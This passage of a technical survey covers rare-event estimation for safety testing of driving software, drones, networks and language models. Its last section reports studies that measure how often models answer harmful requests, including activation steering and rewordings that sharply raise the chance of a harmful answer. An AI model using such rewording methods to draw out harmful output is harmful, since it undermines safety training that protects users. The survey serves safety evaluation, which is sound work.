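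Losing a failure mode can produce this pattern. Suppose two modes each account for half of $\mu$, but the second looks harmless until late in the run and makes up only 1 in 1,000 of the runs that pass the first level. If 100 runs pass, there is a 90% chance that none belongs to the second mode, and the estimate is then about half the true value. In most of the other tests, exactly one run from the second mode passes. That mode then makes up 1 in 100 of the passing runs instead of 1 in 1,000, so the estimate is more than five times too high. Perturbing the copies helps only if a series of small changes can turn a run from the first mode into one from the second, with every intermediate run staying above the threshold.

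Because the estimate is unbiased for every score, Bréhier and colleagues suggest comparing the results from different scores. If the confidence intervals don't overlap, the tester needs more repetitions. Agreement is weaker evidence that the tester has run enough, since all the scores may miss the same failure mode.

### Tests on driving and control software

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied adaptive splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. The simulation placed it among five other cars on a highway for up to ten seconds, with random weather, starting positions and driving behaviour. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes some near misses. About one run in 10,000 failed, or one failure per 1,250 miles. The simulator had no radar, which most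 cars with OpenPilot use, so the real system might have avoided some of these crashes.

For the same number of simulations, splitting had as little as a tenth of the variance of counting, but counting was better for events more common than about one in a thousand. The gain is well below the factor of about 70 that the idealised formula gives for a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ with a conditional probability of 0.1 at each level. Simulations used for Markov moves and copies that stayed too similar probably account for much of the difference. The reference value came from 160,000 ordinary runs, which would contain about 16 failures, so its relative error is about 25%.

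Norden and colleagues also fitted a normalizing flow to the failures and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. This reduced the variance to about a hundredth of that of counting, even when counting got extra runs to make up for the computation used by splitting. The failures fell into four groups, which differed in weather (sun or rain) and in the relative speed of the cars. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software handled this uncertainty poorly and accelerated into that car.

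Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds with gradual penalties. With the score used here, the density at stage $k$ is proportional to

$$p(x)\, e^{-\beta_k \max(0,\; \gamma - f(x))}$$

Failing runs keep their full density, and safe runs lose more density the further they are from failing. As $\beta_k$ grows from zero, the distribution approaches the failure distribution. The estimate is the product of the ratios between the normalising constants of successive stages, with a final correction for the safe runs that remain.

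Because the penalty is gradual, the Markov chain can use the gradient of the score to move towards failure instead of relying on chance. Sinha and colleagues also train a normalizing flow at each stage to transform the samples so that they approximately follow a standard Gaussian. The chain moves more easily in this space, and successive stages overlap more, which makes the ratios easier to estimate.

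They gave every method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. The relative errors over ten trials were:

| Problem | Failure probability | Counting | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
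| Rocket landing, second design | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program A | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B | $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well on the rockets, where the disturbances were 100 numbers describing gusts of wind, but it did worse than counting on the hill problem, which has only two random inputs. Failures in the hill problem lie in a thin, curved region, and small random changes to a failing run usually move it out of that region. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is for splitting. The hill controller was formally proved correct only for starts at zero speed, and the failures appeared once the starting speed varied slightly.

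The two racing programs had nearly the same average reward, 903 and 899, but one was more than twice as likely to fail badly. The simulator provided no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues estimated them from a Gaussian process fitted to the scores. The errors for these two programs exclude any bias, because the reference values were too uncertain to measure it.

### Networks that fail to recover

Practitioners quoted in *From Research to Practice* (2026) say that companies that test driving systems already use subset simulation, and that its main limitation is the large number of random inputs. Some researchers have recently looked for better intermediate levels. *SCARCE* (2026), for example, builds them from learned representations.

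López instead chose levels that an engineer can interpret. His simulated wireless network fails if its delay stays above a limit for five seconds. The score is

$$g = \min\left(\frac{D}{\delta},\, 1\right) + \frac{h}{H}$$

where $D$ is the current delay, $\delta$ the limit, $h$ the number of consecutive steps above it, and $H$ the number that counts as a failure. The levels are 0.1, 1, 1.5 and 2. They mark the first signs of delay, the moment it reaches the limit, the halfway point to failure, and failure itself. Each passing probability shows how often the network gets from one stage of trouble to the next, though levels chosen for their meaning may be unevenly spaced.

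The computing budget of five million time steps allowed about 4,167 ordinary 60-second runs, so the smallest nonzero estimate possible from counting failures is $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Splitting produced estimates several orders of magnitude lower. López and Azarbahram put its resolution at $10^{-8}$, the estimate when one attempt in 100 succeeds at each of the four levels, but an estimate that small is not necessarily accurate.

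Their version keeps simulating at each level until it has at least 20 successes and 100 attempts. Stopping after a success makes the estimated fraction too high, by about $(1-P_k)/20$ in relative terms. If every level is hard to pass, the bias over four levels is roughly 20% and the relative error is about 45%. Requiring 200 successes would reduce the bias to 2% and the error to 14%, but would take about ten times the computation.

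The program can also use the saved states to choose a recovery policy. When a run first reaches the delay limit, the program tries several policies from that state, with 25 continuations each, and chooses the one with the best balance of risk and cost. It then discards these continuations and restarts from the saved state with fresh randomness, so the trials don't affect the failure estimate.

López and Azarbahram also replaced the simulator with a diffusion model trained on 20,000 simulated runs. The model generates the next 16 delays from the last 64, and different random noise gives different continuations, which is all that branching requires. The resulting failure probabilities closely followed those from the original simulator. This comparison is an important check because the training gave extra weight to future delays above the limit, which could make such delays look more common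 than they are. An engineer who has only recorded data from a real network cannot make the comparison for failures too rare to appear in the data.

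## Sampling from the distribution of failures

Splitting produces a set of failing runs as well as an estimate of $\mu$. Engineers may find the runs more useful than the estimate, because the runs show which failure modes are frequent and what the failures have in common. Some methods aim mainly to produce such a set, and try to draw runs from the failure distribution so that a mode that causes 80% of failures in operation also makes up about 80% of the samples.

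Even perfect samples don't reveal how rare failures are. In the example with five sensor readings, the sequences 11100, 01110 and 00111 each make up 32.9% of failures. If the dropout rate were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the failure probability would be about a thousand times lower. Each sequence would then make up 33.3% of failures, so the samples would look much the same.

The tester can also estimate $\mu$ by generating the failures from a distribution whose density the tester can calculate, then applying importance weights. Alternatively, the tester can estimate the normalising constant through a series of distributions that connects the failure distribution to the disturbance model, whose normalising constant is 1.

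### Markov chains that follow gradients

Markov chains, which SPAIS uses to train its proposal, can also sample failures directly. As in SPAIS, they need a softened failure condition to find their way from safe runs to failures. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, base theirs on $\Delta(\tau)$, the distance to failure, which is zero for a failing run. They sample from

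$$\tilde{p}(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{-\Delta(\tau)^2 / 2\varepsilon}$$

with $\varepsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.1. All failures get the same factor of 1, so they stay in the right proportions, and the tester can discard the near misses. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the density smoother but produces more near misses. For a single standard Gaussian disturbance that causes a failure beyond 5 or −5, about half the samples are failures with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but only 8% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

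The chain uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the disturbance sequence as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high density. In each round, the program pushes the ball in a random direction, follows it in small steps, and proposes its final position as the next sample. The ball can travel a long way and still end up at a plausible failure, whereas a random change of the same size to hundreds of disturbances would usually not produce one.

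The sampler needs the gradient of the log-density with respect to every disturbance. Delecki and colleagues compute it by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the simulator and the controller. The tester therefore needs the code of both, in a form that the differentiation software can handle, so the system is no longer a black box. In one of their tests, the original controller was a lookup table, which has no useful gradient, so they trained a neural network to imitate the table and tested the network instead. The failures they found may not be failures of the table.

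Gradients don't help a chain move between distant failure modes. In the example with one disturbance, the density midway between the two modes is about $10^{49}$ times lower than near either of them, even with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Delecki and colleagues therefore run 10 to 30 chains from different starting points. This finds more modes, but if the chains never move between modes, the number of samples from each mode depends on how many chains started near it rather than on how likely the mode is.

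The table shows the share of samples that were failures in their three tests. Particle Gibbs is a Markov chain method that doesn't use gradients.

| System | HMC | Particle Gibbs | Disturbance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural network controller | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 16% | 0.02% | 0.003% |

Only the last column estimates a failure probability. Computing gradients makes HMC slow. On the lander, it took 375 minutes, compared with 13 for ordinary sampling. According to Delecki and colleagues' figures, HMC still found 2 to 9 times as many failures per second as ordinary sampling.

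The failures HMC found were also more varied. In the pedestrian scenario, the other two methods found only collisions caused by sensor errors. HMC also found some in which the pedestrian changed course, including a few in which the car had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. On the lander, the most likely failures began with small errors that made the altitude seem lower than it was. A larger error then made it seem higher than it was, just when the lander should have increased its thrust.

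### Starting from a known failure

*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, by Lipkis and Agogino, describes a NASA method that treats the controller as a black box. The method first uses adaptive stress testing to find a likely failure, then starts a Markov chain there. Each step adds random noise to the current disturbance sequence $x$ and simulates the result, $x'$. If the run fails, the chain moves to $x'$ with probability $\min(1, p(x')/p(x))$; otherwise it stays at $x$.

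A Markov chain can propose a new run by adding noise drawn from the disturbance model to the current run's disturbances. This works for short runs. In a run with 200 standard Gaussian disturbances, the added noise typically lowers the density by a factor of about $e^{100}$, so the chain would almost never move. Longer runs need smaller changes, so the chain takes longer to explore the distribution.

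To estimate $\mu$, Lipkis and Agogino use path sampling, a technique from computational physics. Let $d(x)$ be the smallest distance to failure during the run. In a slightly simpler notation than theirs, they use the same gradual penalty as neural bridge sampling:

$$p_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-\lambda d(x)}$$

As $\lambda$ grows from zero, the normalising constant falls from 1 to $\mu$. A small increase in $\lambda$ reduces the logarithm of the constant by that increase times the average distance, so

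$$\ln \mu = -\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\lambda}[d(x)]\, d\lambda$$

The tester can estimate each average from a chain, because it requires only ordinary samples from $p_\lambda$. For the five sensor readings, let $d$ be the number of further consecutive dropouts needed for a failure. Its average is 2.95 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.98 at $\lambda = 5$ and 0.006 at $\lambda = 10$. The area under the whole curve is 12.72, so the failure probability is $e^{-12.72}$, or about three in a million.

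In the first test, random disturbances change a drone's altitude at each of five steps, and the drone fails if it drops by more than 15 metres. The exact failure probability is $9.85 \times 10^{-12}$, and its natural logarithm is −25.343. After 100,000 simulations for the search and 10 million for the chains, the estimate of the logarithm was −25.480, with a standard error of 0.575. The estimated probability is 13% below the true value, but this accuracy was partly luck, since one standard error corresponds to a factor of 1.8. Estimating the probability by counting failures would take about 300 billion runs for similar precision.

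Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimated logarithm was too high by 0.7 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 0.575, that would make the probability about 50% too high. Lipkis and Agogino leave the cause for further study, but the way they choose $\lambda$ probably contributes. They draw it at random from a distribution that almost never produces values close to zero, and give those values very large weights. As with a poor importance sampling proposal, the variance of the weighted terms is infinite, and most tests miss part of the area under the curve. A fixed grid of $\lambda$ values would avoid this.

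The second test has a more realistic fault. A hovering drone corrects its position along one axis at a time, and a sign error in its code stops it from correcting drift along the diagonals. The search found these diagonal paths, and the chains then generated many failures along them. An ordinary test with 10 million runs found no failures. Lipkis and Agogino don't report a failure probability for this system.

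In neural bridge sampling, Sinha and colleagues instead compare samples from neighbouring stages. If $\rho_k$ is the density at stage $k$ before normalising and $Z_k$ its constant, the ratio is

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\big[\sqrt{\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}/\rho_k}\,\big]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is an average over samples from stage $k$. In theory, the computation needed for a given relative error grows with $(\ln\mu)^2$, so going from a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-9}$ multiplies it by nine, compared with a million for counting. That result assumes that the chains explore each stage thoroughly, which is doubtful when there are several distant failure modes.

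### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A trained generative model can produce each failure independently, so there is no chain to get stuck. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* introduced one such method, DiFS, which trains a diffusion model to remove noise added step by step to disturbance sequences. The model also receives the robustness $r$ of the original sequence, so the tester can later request sequences with a particular robustness. Unlike with $f$, low values of $r$ are the dangerous ones.

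Few or none of the first sequences fail, so DiFS has to approach failure gradually:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them, record the robustness of each, and train the diffusion model on the results.
2. Set a threshold at the robustness that the least safe fraction $\alpha$ of the runs reached, or at the failure level if that is higher.
3. Generate new sequences, asking for robustness values spread evenly between the failure level and the threshold.
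4. Simulate these sequences and record the robustness they really have.
5. Add them to the stored data, lower the threshold as in step 2, and retrain the model on the least safe part of the data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the new sequences fail.

Asking for a range of values in step 3 matters because the early model has seen no failures and may generate poor sequences if asked for one. On a two-dimensional toy problem, DiFS needed an average of four rounds when the model received the robustness and eight when it didn't. (The paper lists the failure probability of this problem as $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$, but the exact value is $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$, as Sinha and colleagues give it.)

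Unlike the cross-entropy method, DiFS doesn't weight its training data. Most of the data come from earlier versions of the model, so if one version produces too few failures of some kind, the next has fewer examples of that kind to learn from. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the final proportions of each kind of failure are right.

The experiments compared 1,000 samples from each method with 1,000 failures found by ordinary sampling. For the lunar lander, which touches down outside its landing pad with a probability of $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$, collecting those failures took two billion simulations and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Coverage is the share of these genuine failures that have a generated sample nearby, where "nearby" means no farther away than the fifth-nearest genuine failure. Density is higher when the generated samples lie where genuine failures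 are crowded together, and it can exceed 1. The results for the two largest problems, with 100,000 simulations per method, were:

| Problem | Method | Share of samples that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 400 inputs | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | Cross-entropy, two Gaussians | 0% | – | – |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16, 1,200 inputs | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
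| | Cross-entropy, two Gaussians | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

Two independent sets of genuine failures would have a coverage of about 0.97, so DiFS did as well on the F-16 as this measure can show, and somewhat worse on the lander. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail most often but reproduced almost none of the variety in its failures, which is unsurprising since it searches for a single most likely failure.

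Diffusion models can still miss failure modes. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes an attempt to train one model on four driving scenarios. Because the data were unbalanced, the model missed failures in which the other vehicle came from certain branches of the road. Each scenario therefore needed its own model.

The DiFS experiments don't estimate $\mu$. Unlike a normalizing flow, a diffusion model doesn't readily give the density of its samples, because that density is an integral over all the noisy versions that could have led to each one. A tester can avoid this integral by weighting the entire denoising path. Let $y_0$ be the finished sequence and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ its noisier versions. If $g$ is the density of generating this path and $n$ the density of adding the noise in the forward direction, the weight is

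$$w = \frac{p(y_0)\; n(y_1, \dots, y_K \mid y_0)}{g(y_0, y_1, \dots, y_K)}$$

Both $n$ and $g$ are products of Gaussians, so they are easy to calculate, and the usual weighted average then estimates $\mu$. But each weight has a factor for every denoising step, so the weights may vary greatly between samples. Calculating them also requires the density $p$, and Khandait and colleagues remark that an explicit likelihood is rarely available in realistic testing of autonomous systems.

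### A test on a commercial truck

Warner and colleagues were the first to apply adaptive stress testing and DiFS to commercial driving software, in a study supported by the trucking company Torc Robotics. They used the cut-in scenario, with random errors in the other vehicle's perceived position. The standard deviations of these errors along and across the road are

$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2$$

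where $x$ and $y$ are the distances to the vehicle in each direction.

Warner and colleagues treat these numbers, which were not measured on a real sensor, as the largest errors that a safety specification would allow. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one, but this doesn't follow if real errors persist over time. A badly calibrated sensor may always place the other vehicle slightly too far to the left, whereas the model's errors are independent from step to step and tend to cancel out.

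Each of the two methods had 1,000 simulations for training. The results afterwards were:

| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability of collisions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance model | 2,000 | 0% | – | 26 h 14 min |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 5 h 32 min |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 3 h 53 min |

The log-probability is the sum of the log-densities of the errors at each step. The gap of about 1,380 corresponds to a factor of $10^{599}$ in density, so the collisions found by adaptive stress testing required far less plausible errors, although the method is meant to find the most likely failure. Warner and colleagues describe the DiFS collisions as about as likely as ordinary runs, but their comparison favors collisions because they sum the log-densities only up to the collision, or over the whole run if there is none. Under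 this noise model, an ordinary step lowers the sum by at least 1.2 on average, so stopping early makes a collision look more likely.

A trained program chose the errors in both cases, so neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is the truck's failure probability. The share of collisions depends heavily on how that program was trained. When Warner and colleagues tried different settings for adaptive stress testing with the same truck and noise model, a learning rate of 0.0003 led to collisions in 96% of runs, and a rate of 0.001 led to collisions in only 3%. The low figure for DiFS may also reflect its short training, which used a hundredth as many simulations as the training for the lander and the F-16.

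Estimating $\mu$ from either result would require the importance weight of every collision, but the published log-probabilities give only the numerator of each weight, $p$. The only direct evidence about $\mu$ is the upper limit of about 0.15% from the ordinary test, and the true value could be many orders of magnitude lower.

The DiFS runs are still informative about how the truck fails. Nine of the 300 ended in a collision, and another ten came within 1.5 seconds of one. In four of the nine collisions, the truck would at some point have had to brake harder than it physically can to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software, because the truck could have braked in time.

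### Mode collapse and groups of failures

Adaptive stress testing found many collisions, but Warner and colleagues report mode collapse, meaning that the failures followed a similar pattern. The trained policy also caused a collision in all 200 runs of two altered scenarios, in which the other vehicle cut in 5 metres closer or farther away. The truck is therefore vulnerable at more than one cut-in distance, but these runs don't show what other weaknesses it has.

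Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to 300 of these failures to describe the pattern. PCA finds the directions in which a set of sequences varies most, so that a few numbers can summarise each sequence. A clustering algorithm then divided the failures into three groups. Reversing the PCA calculation for each group gives a typical error sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure".

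The eigenfailures revealed a flaw in the search. A collision requires errors that shift the perceived vehicle to the left, but the policy first shifted it to the right for no benefit. The three groups therefore partly reflect the search program's behavior, and their sizes don't show how common each kind of failure would be on the road.

The errors along the road varied more between failures than the sideways errors did, and their first three components explained only 40% of the variation. Warner and colleagues conclude that errors along the road influence the outcome more. But the noise model makes those errors several times larger than the sideways ones, and an error that is essential for a collision should look similar in every failure. The sideways errors were more consistent, which could equally mean that they matter more.

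Replaying the eigenfailures in the simulator is a more direct test. They caused collisions in every scenario that Warner and colleagues tried, so engineers can use them to check whether a software change has fixed the problem.

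## Rare failures in the outputs of language models

A language model's output is random even though the model has no noisy sensors. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it draws one at random and adds it to the text. These draws are the disturbances, and the state is the text so far.

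Let $c$ be the prompt, $y$ the output, $y_t$ its token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that. The failure probability for this prompt is

$$\mu(c) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y \text{ is a failure}\}\big], \qquad p(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})$$

The indicator judges the whole output. If the tester draws the output from a different model $q$, the importance weight is a product of one ratio per token:

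$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})}$$

The same formula works for an agent that calls tools. The probabilities of the tools' responses cancel, as a simulator's do, so only the tokens the agent writes contribute factors.

Testing a language model is easier in some ways than testing a truck. Warner and colleagues had to assume how large sensor errors are, but a language model is its own disturbance model, so anyone who can read its token probabilities knows $p$ exactly. For plain text, a tester can also return to any earlier state by giving the model the text up to that point again.

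The main difficulty with language model outputs is that they have no natural miss distance. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of an agent that deletes important data. A tester can check afterwards whether it did, but no natural score shows how close a harmless run came to doing so. The ideal score is the probability of failure given the text so far, which would also give a zero-variance proposal, but computing it requires a sum over all possible continuations. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a ten-token output has about $10^{47}$ possibilities. A tester also can't increase a token slightly, as they could a sensor error.

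### One prompt, many prompts and many queries

For a fixed prompt, $\mu(c)$ measures only the randomness of the output. The risk per query in actual use is the average of $\mu(c)$ over the prompts that users send. Over $n$ queries, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - \mu(c_i)\big)$$

These quantities can be very different. Suppose users send 1,000 prompts equally often, and the model fails on one of them 10% of the time and never on the others. The average risk is $10^{-4}$ per query, and the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 7,000 queries. A tester who picks 100 of the prompts at random has a 90% chance of leaving out the dangerous one, in which case they won't find the failure however many outputs they sample for those 100 prompts.

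Failures with small probabilities matter when a language model receives many queries. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a failure with an average probability of $10^{-6}$ per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### Asking the same question thousands of times

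Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around their safety training. They first took a single answer to each request, always choosing the most likely token, and then drew 10,000 random answers. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Single answer | 10,000 random answers |
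|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would get at least one flag on about 18% of requests, which is as high as the figure for Olmo.

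Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request. Their proposal is the same model with its activations (the numbers it computes internally) shifted to make harmful answers more common. They can blend its token probabilities with those of the original model, or switch back to the original partway through an answer. After the switch, each token's likelihood ratio is 1, so the rest of the answer adds no variation to the weights. They choose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method.

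They report that this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The evidence is weak at that level, because each reference value comes from 10,000 ordinary answers, which contain one failure on average if the probability is $10^{-4}$. The comparison also leaves out requests with a reference value of zero. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ is therefore included only if at least one of its 10,000 answers was a failure, which makes its reference value at least ten times too high.

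### A modified copy of the model as the proposal

Yang and colleagues use a copy of the model with altered weights (here the model's learned parameters, not importance weights). They train the copy to make a chosen event more likely while keeping its token probabilities close to the original's. The reason for doing both is clear from the relative variance of one run's contribution, which they split into two parts. If $r$ is the share of the proposal's runs that fail and $v$ is the relative variance of the importance weights among those runs, it equals

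$$\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{v}{r}$$

In the example with five sensor readings and a dropout rate of 0.5, $r$ is 0.25 and $v$ is 1.6. The two terms are 3 and 6.4, which add up to the 9.4 found earlier. Uneven weights cause most of the variance, since they account for the 6.4.

Training needs a signal before any failures have occurred, so Yang and colleagues leave the event as a yes-or-no condition and guide the training with a separate score. If the event is that a certain token appears in the output, the score is the average log-probability that the model gives to this token. The event stays rare if the penalty for diverging from the original model is too strong, but if the penalty is too weak, the copy learns only a few ways of producing the event (mode collapse) and the estimate is far too low. The program adjusts the penalty during training based on the effective sample size, although this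 can't detect mode collapse.

They tested the method on 319 events, with probabilities down to about $10^{-9}$, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a single token, $v$, in an output of 10 to 50 tokens, because these have accurate reference values. Instead of waiting for the token to appear, a tester can add up the probability that the model gives it at each step, stopping once it appears:

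$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(v \mid c, y_{<t})\; \mathbb{1}\{v \text{ has not appeared yet}\}$$

The expected value of this sum is the probability of the event, and every run contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. About a million runs gave relative errors of around 1% for events with probabilities near $10^{-9}$. Counting would need $10^{11}$ runs for a relative error of 10%. Importance sampling isn't needed for these events, but their known probabilities make them useful for testing it.

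For the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, each estimate used 128 runs after training. The 95th-percentile error of repeated estimates, averaged over these events, was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. The estimates are crude, but accurate enough to distinguish a probability of $10^{-9}$ from one of $10^{-6}$.

For GPT-2 events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as counting, with training included. For outputs of 50 tokens, estimating a probability to within a factor of ten took an average of 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 25 days for counting. The average number of runs was 1,103, but the method worked better for some events than others. Training takes 18 minutes and 1,103 runs take less than one minute, so an average of 37 minutes means that at least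 one of the ten events took more than 45,000 runs.

The gains were smaller for more complicated events. The largest gain was a factor of 35 when three given tokens had to appear in a fixed order, and a factor of 11 when they could appear in any order. For combinations more common than about $10^{-4}$, counting was faster because training took longer than drawing the runs. Errors were also larger on Gemma-2, which Yang and colleagues tested only with outputs of ten tokens.

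Both this method and Angell and colleagues' method need the weights of the model being tested, so neither is a black-box method. A company can use either on its own models, but an outside tester who can only send prompts can't.

### Sampling from the original model

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain that needs only the model's outputs. At each step, the program cuts the current text at a random point and has the model generate a new ending. If the text's score changes from $f$ to $f'$, the program accepts the new text with a probability of about $\min(1, e^{\beta(f'-f)})$. The model generated both endings, so its token probabilities cancel. The program runs chains with different values of $\beta$ and combines the samples to estimate how often each score occurs in ordinary outputs.

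They applied this to TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They scored the text with a readability index based on word and sentence length. With about 400 million generated tokens, the chains reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling did with a similar number of tokens. The estimates for the most extreme texts are rough, since some changed by nearly their full value when the chains ran twice as long. The samples also revealed a failure in which the model repeats a syllable dozens of times and gives the result a high probability, though nothing like it occurs in the training stories.

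The chain needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. Yang and colleagues tried it on five of their GPT-2 token events, using the same guiding score as for their own method:

| True probability | Modified copy | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
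| $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |

The chain had 38% more computing time by their accounting, but they didn't tune its settings for each event, and its developers might have.

Liu and colleagues use a method related to splitting. The model writes many answers in parallel. At checkpoints, the program sorts the unfinished answers into groups and copies or discards some of them, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if 2 of 100 equally weighted answers look likely to fail, the program can replace them with 50 copies that share their weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. If five of these copies fail, they contribute 0.002 to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups.

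The improvement so far is small. For a toxic story with a probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$, the best version was about twice as efficient as counting. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as counting, probably because the first few words of a story are a poor guide to how it will end. The better versions group early text by the model's internal activations, which again requires access to the model. In the same test, Angell and colleagues' method gave somewhat more variable estimates than counting would, although they designed it for a different task.

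Results sampled from the original model stay valid if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the runs were complete, which raised the true probability from about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. Two methods with proposals built for the old threshold then gave estimates about 60% too low. The best versions of their own method were within about 2% of the reference value, which is not precise enough to confirm such close agreement.

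### Failures that depend on the prompt

When the prompt varies, the tester can search for prompts that cause failures and weight them by how common they are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies the simplest case, in which the model always outputs its most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the input, which follows a precisely defined distribution. The paper compares importance sampling over inputs with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates it to the rare output. Extrapolation can give an estimate without finding an input that causes the failure, but it depends on the fitted distribution being accurate far from the data.

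*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) applies the cross-entropy method to school mathematics problems. Each problem is a template with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. A failure is a wrong answer after a majority vote over several attempts. The method learns which names and numbers to choose more often, and needs only the model's answers.

The method works well because the failures are concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. For example, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template. On a third template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would miss. These rates are closer to 99.9% or 99.99% reliability than to the 99.999% suggested by the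 paper's title. Kim and colleagues left out model-template combinations with too few failures to measure.

For one model and template, the saving rose from a factor of 3.7 with 4 votes to a factor of 16 with 16 votes. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to voting removing random mistakes and leaving systematic ones. Their choice of proposal may also contribute. They aim to sample prompts in proportion to $p(c)\,\mu(c)$, which is the best choice only when each prompt either always fails or never fails, and adding votes brings the problems closer to that condition.

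Small changes in wording can also greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to evade any safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability was $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ in the original wording and 0.28 in the most dangerous rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates do produce harmful answers. The lowest estimates have not been checked this way, and mode collapse would make them too low.

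### Forecasting risk over many queries

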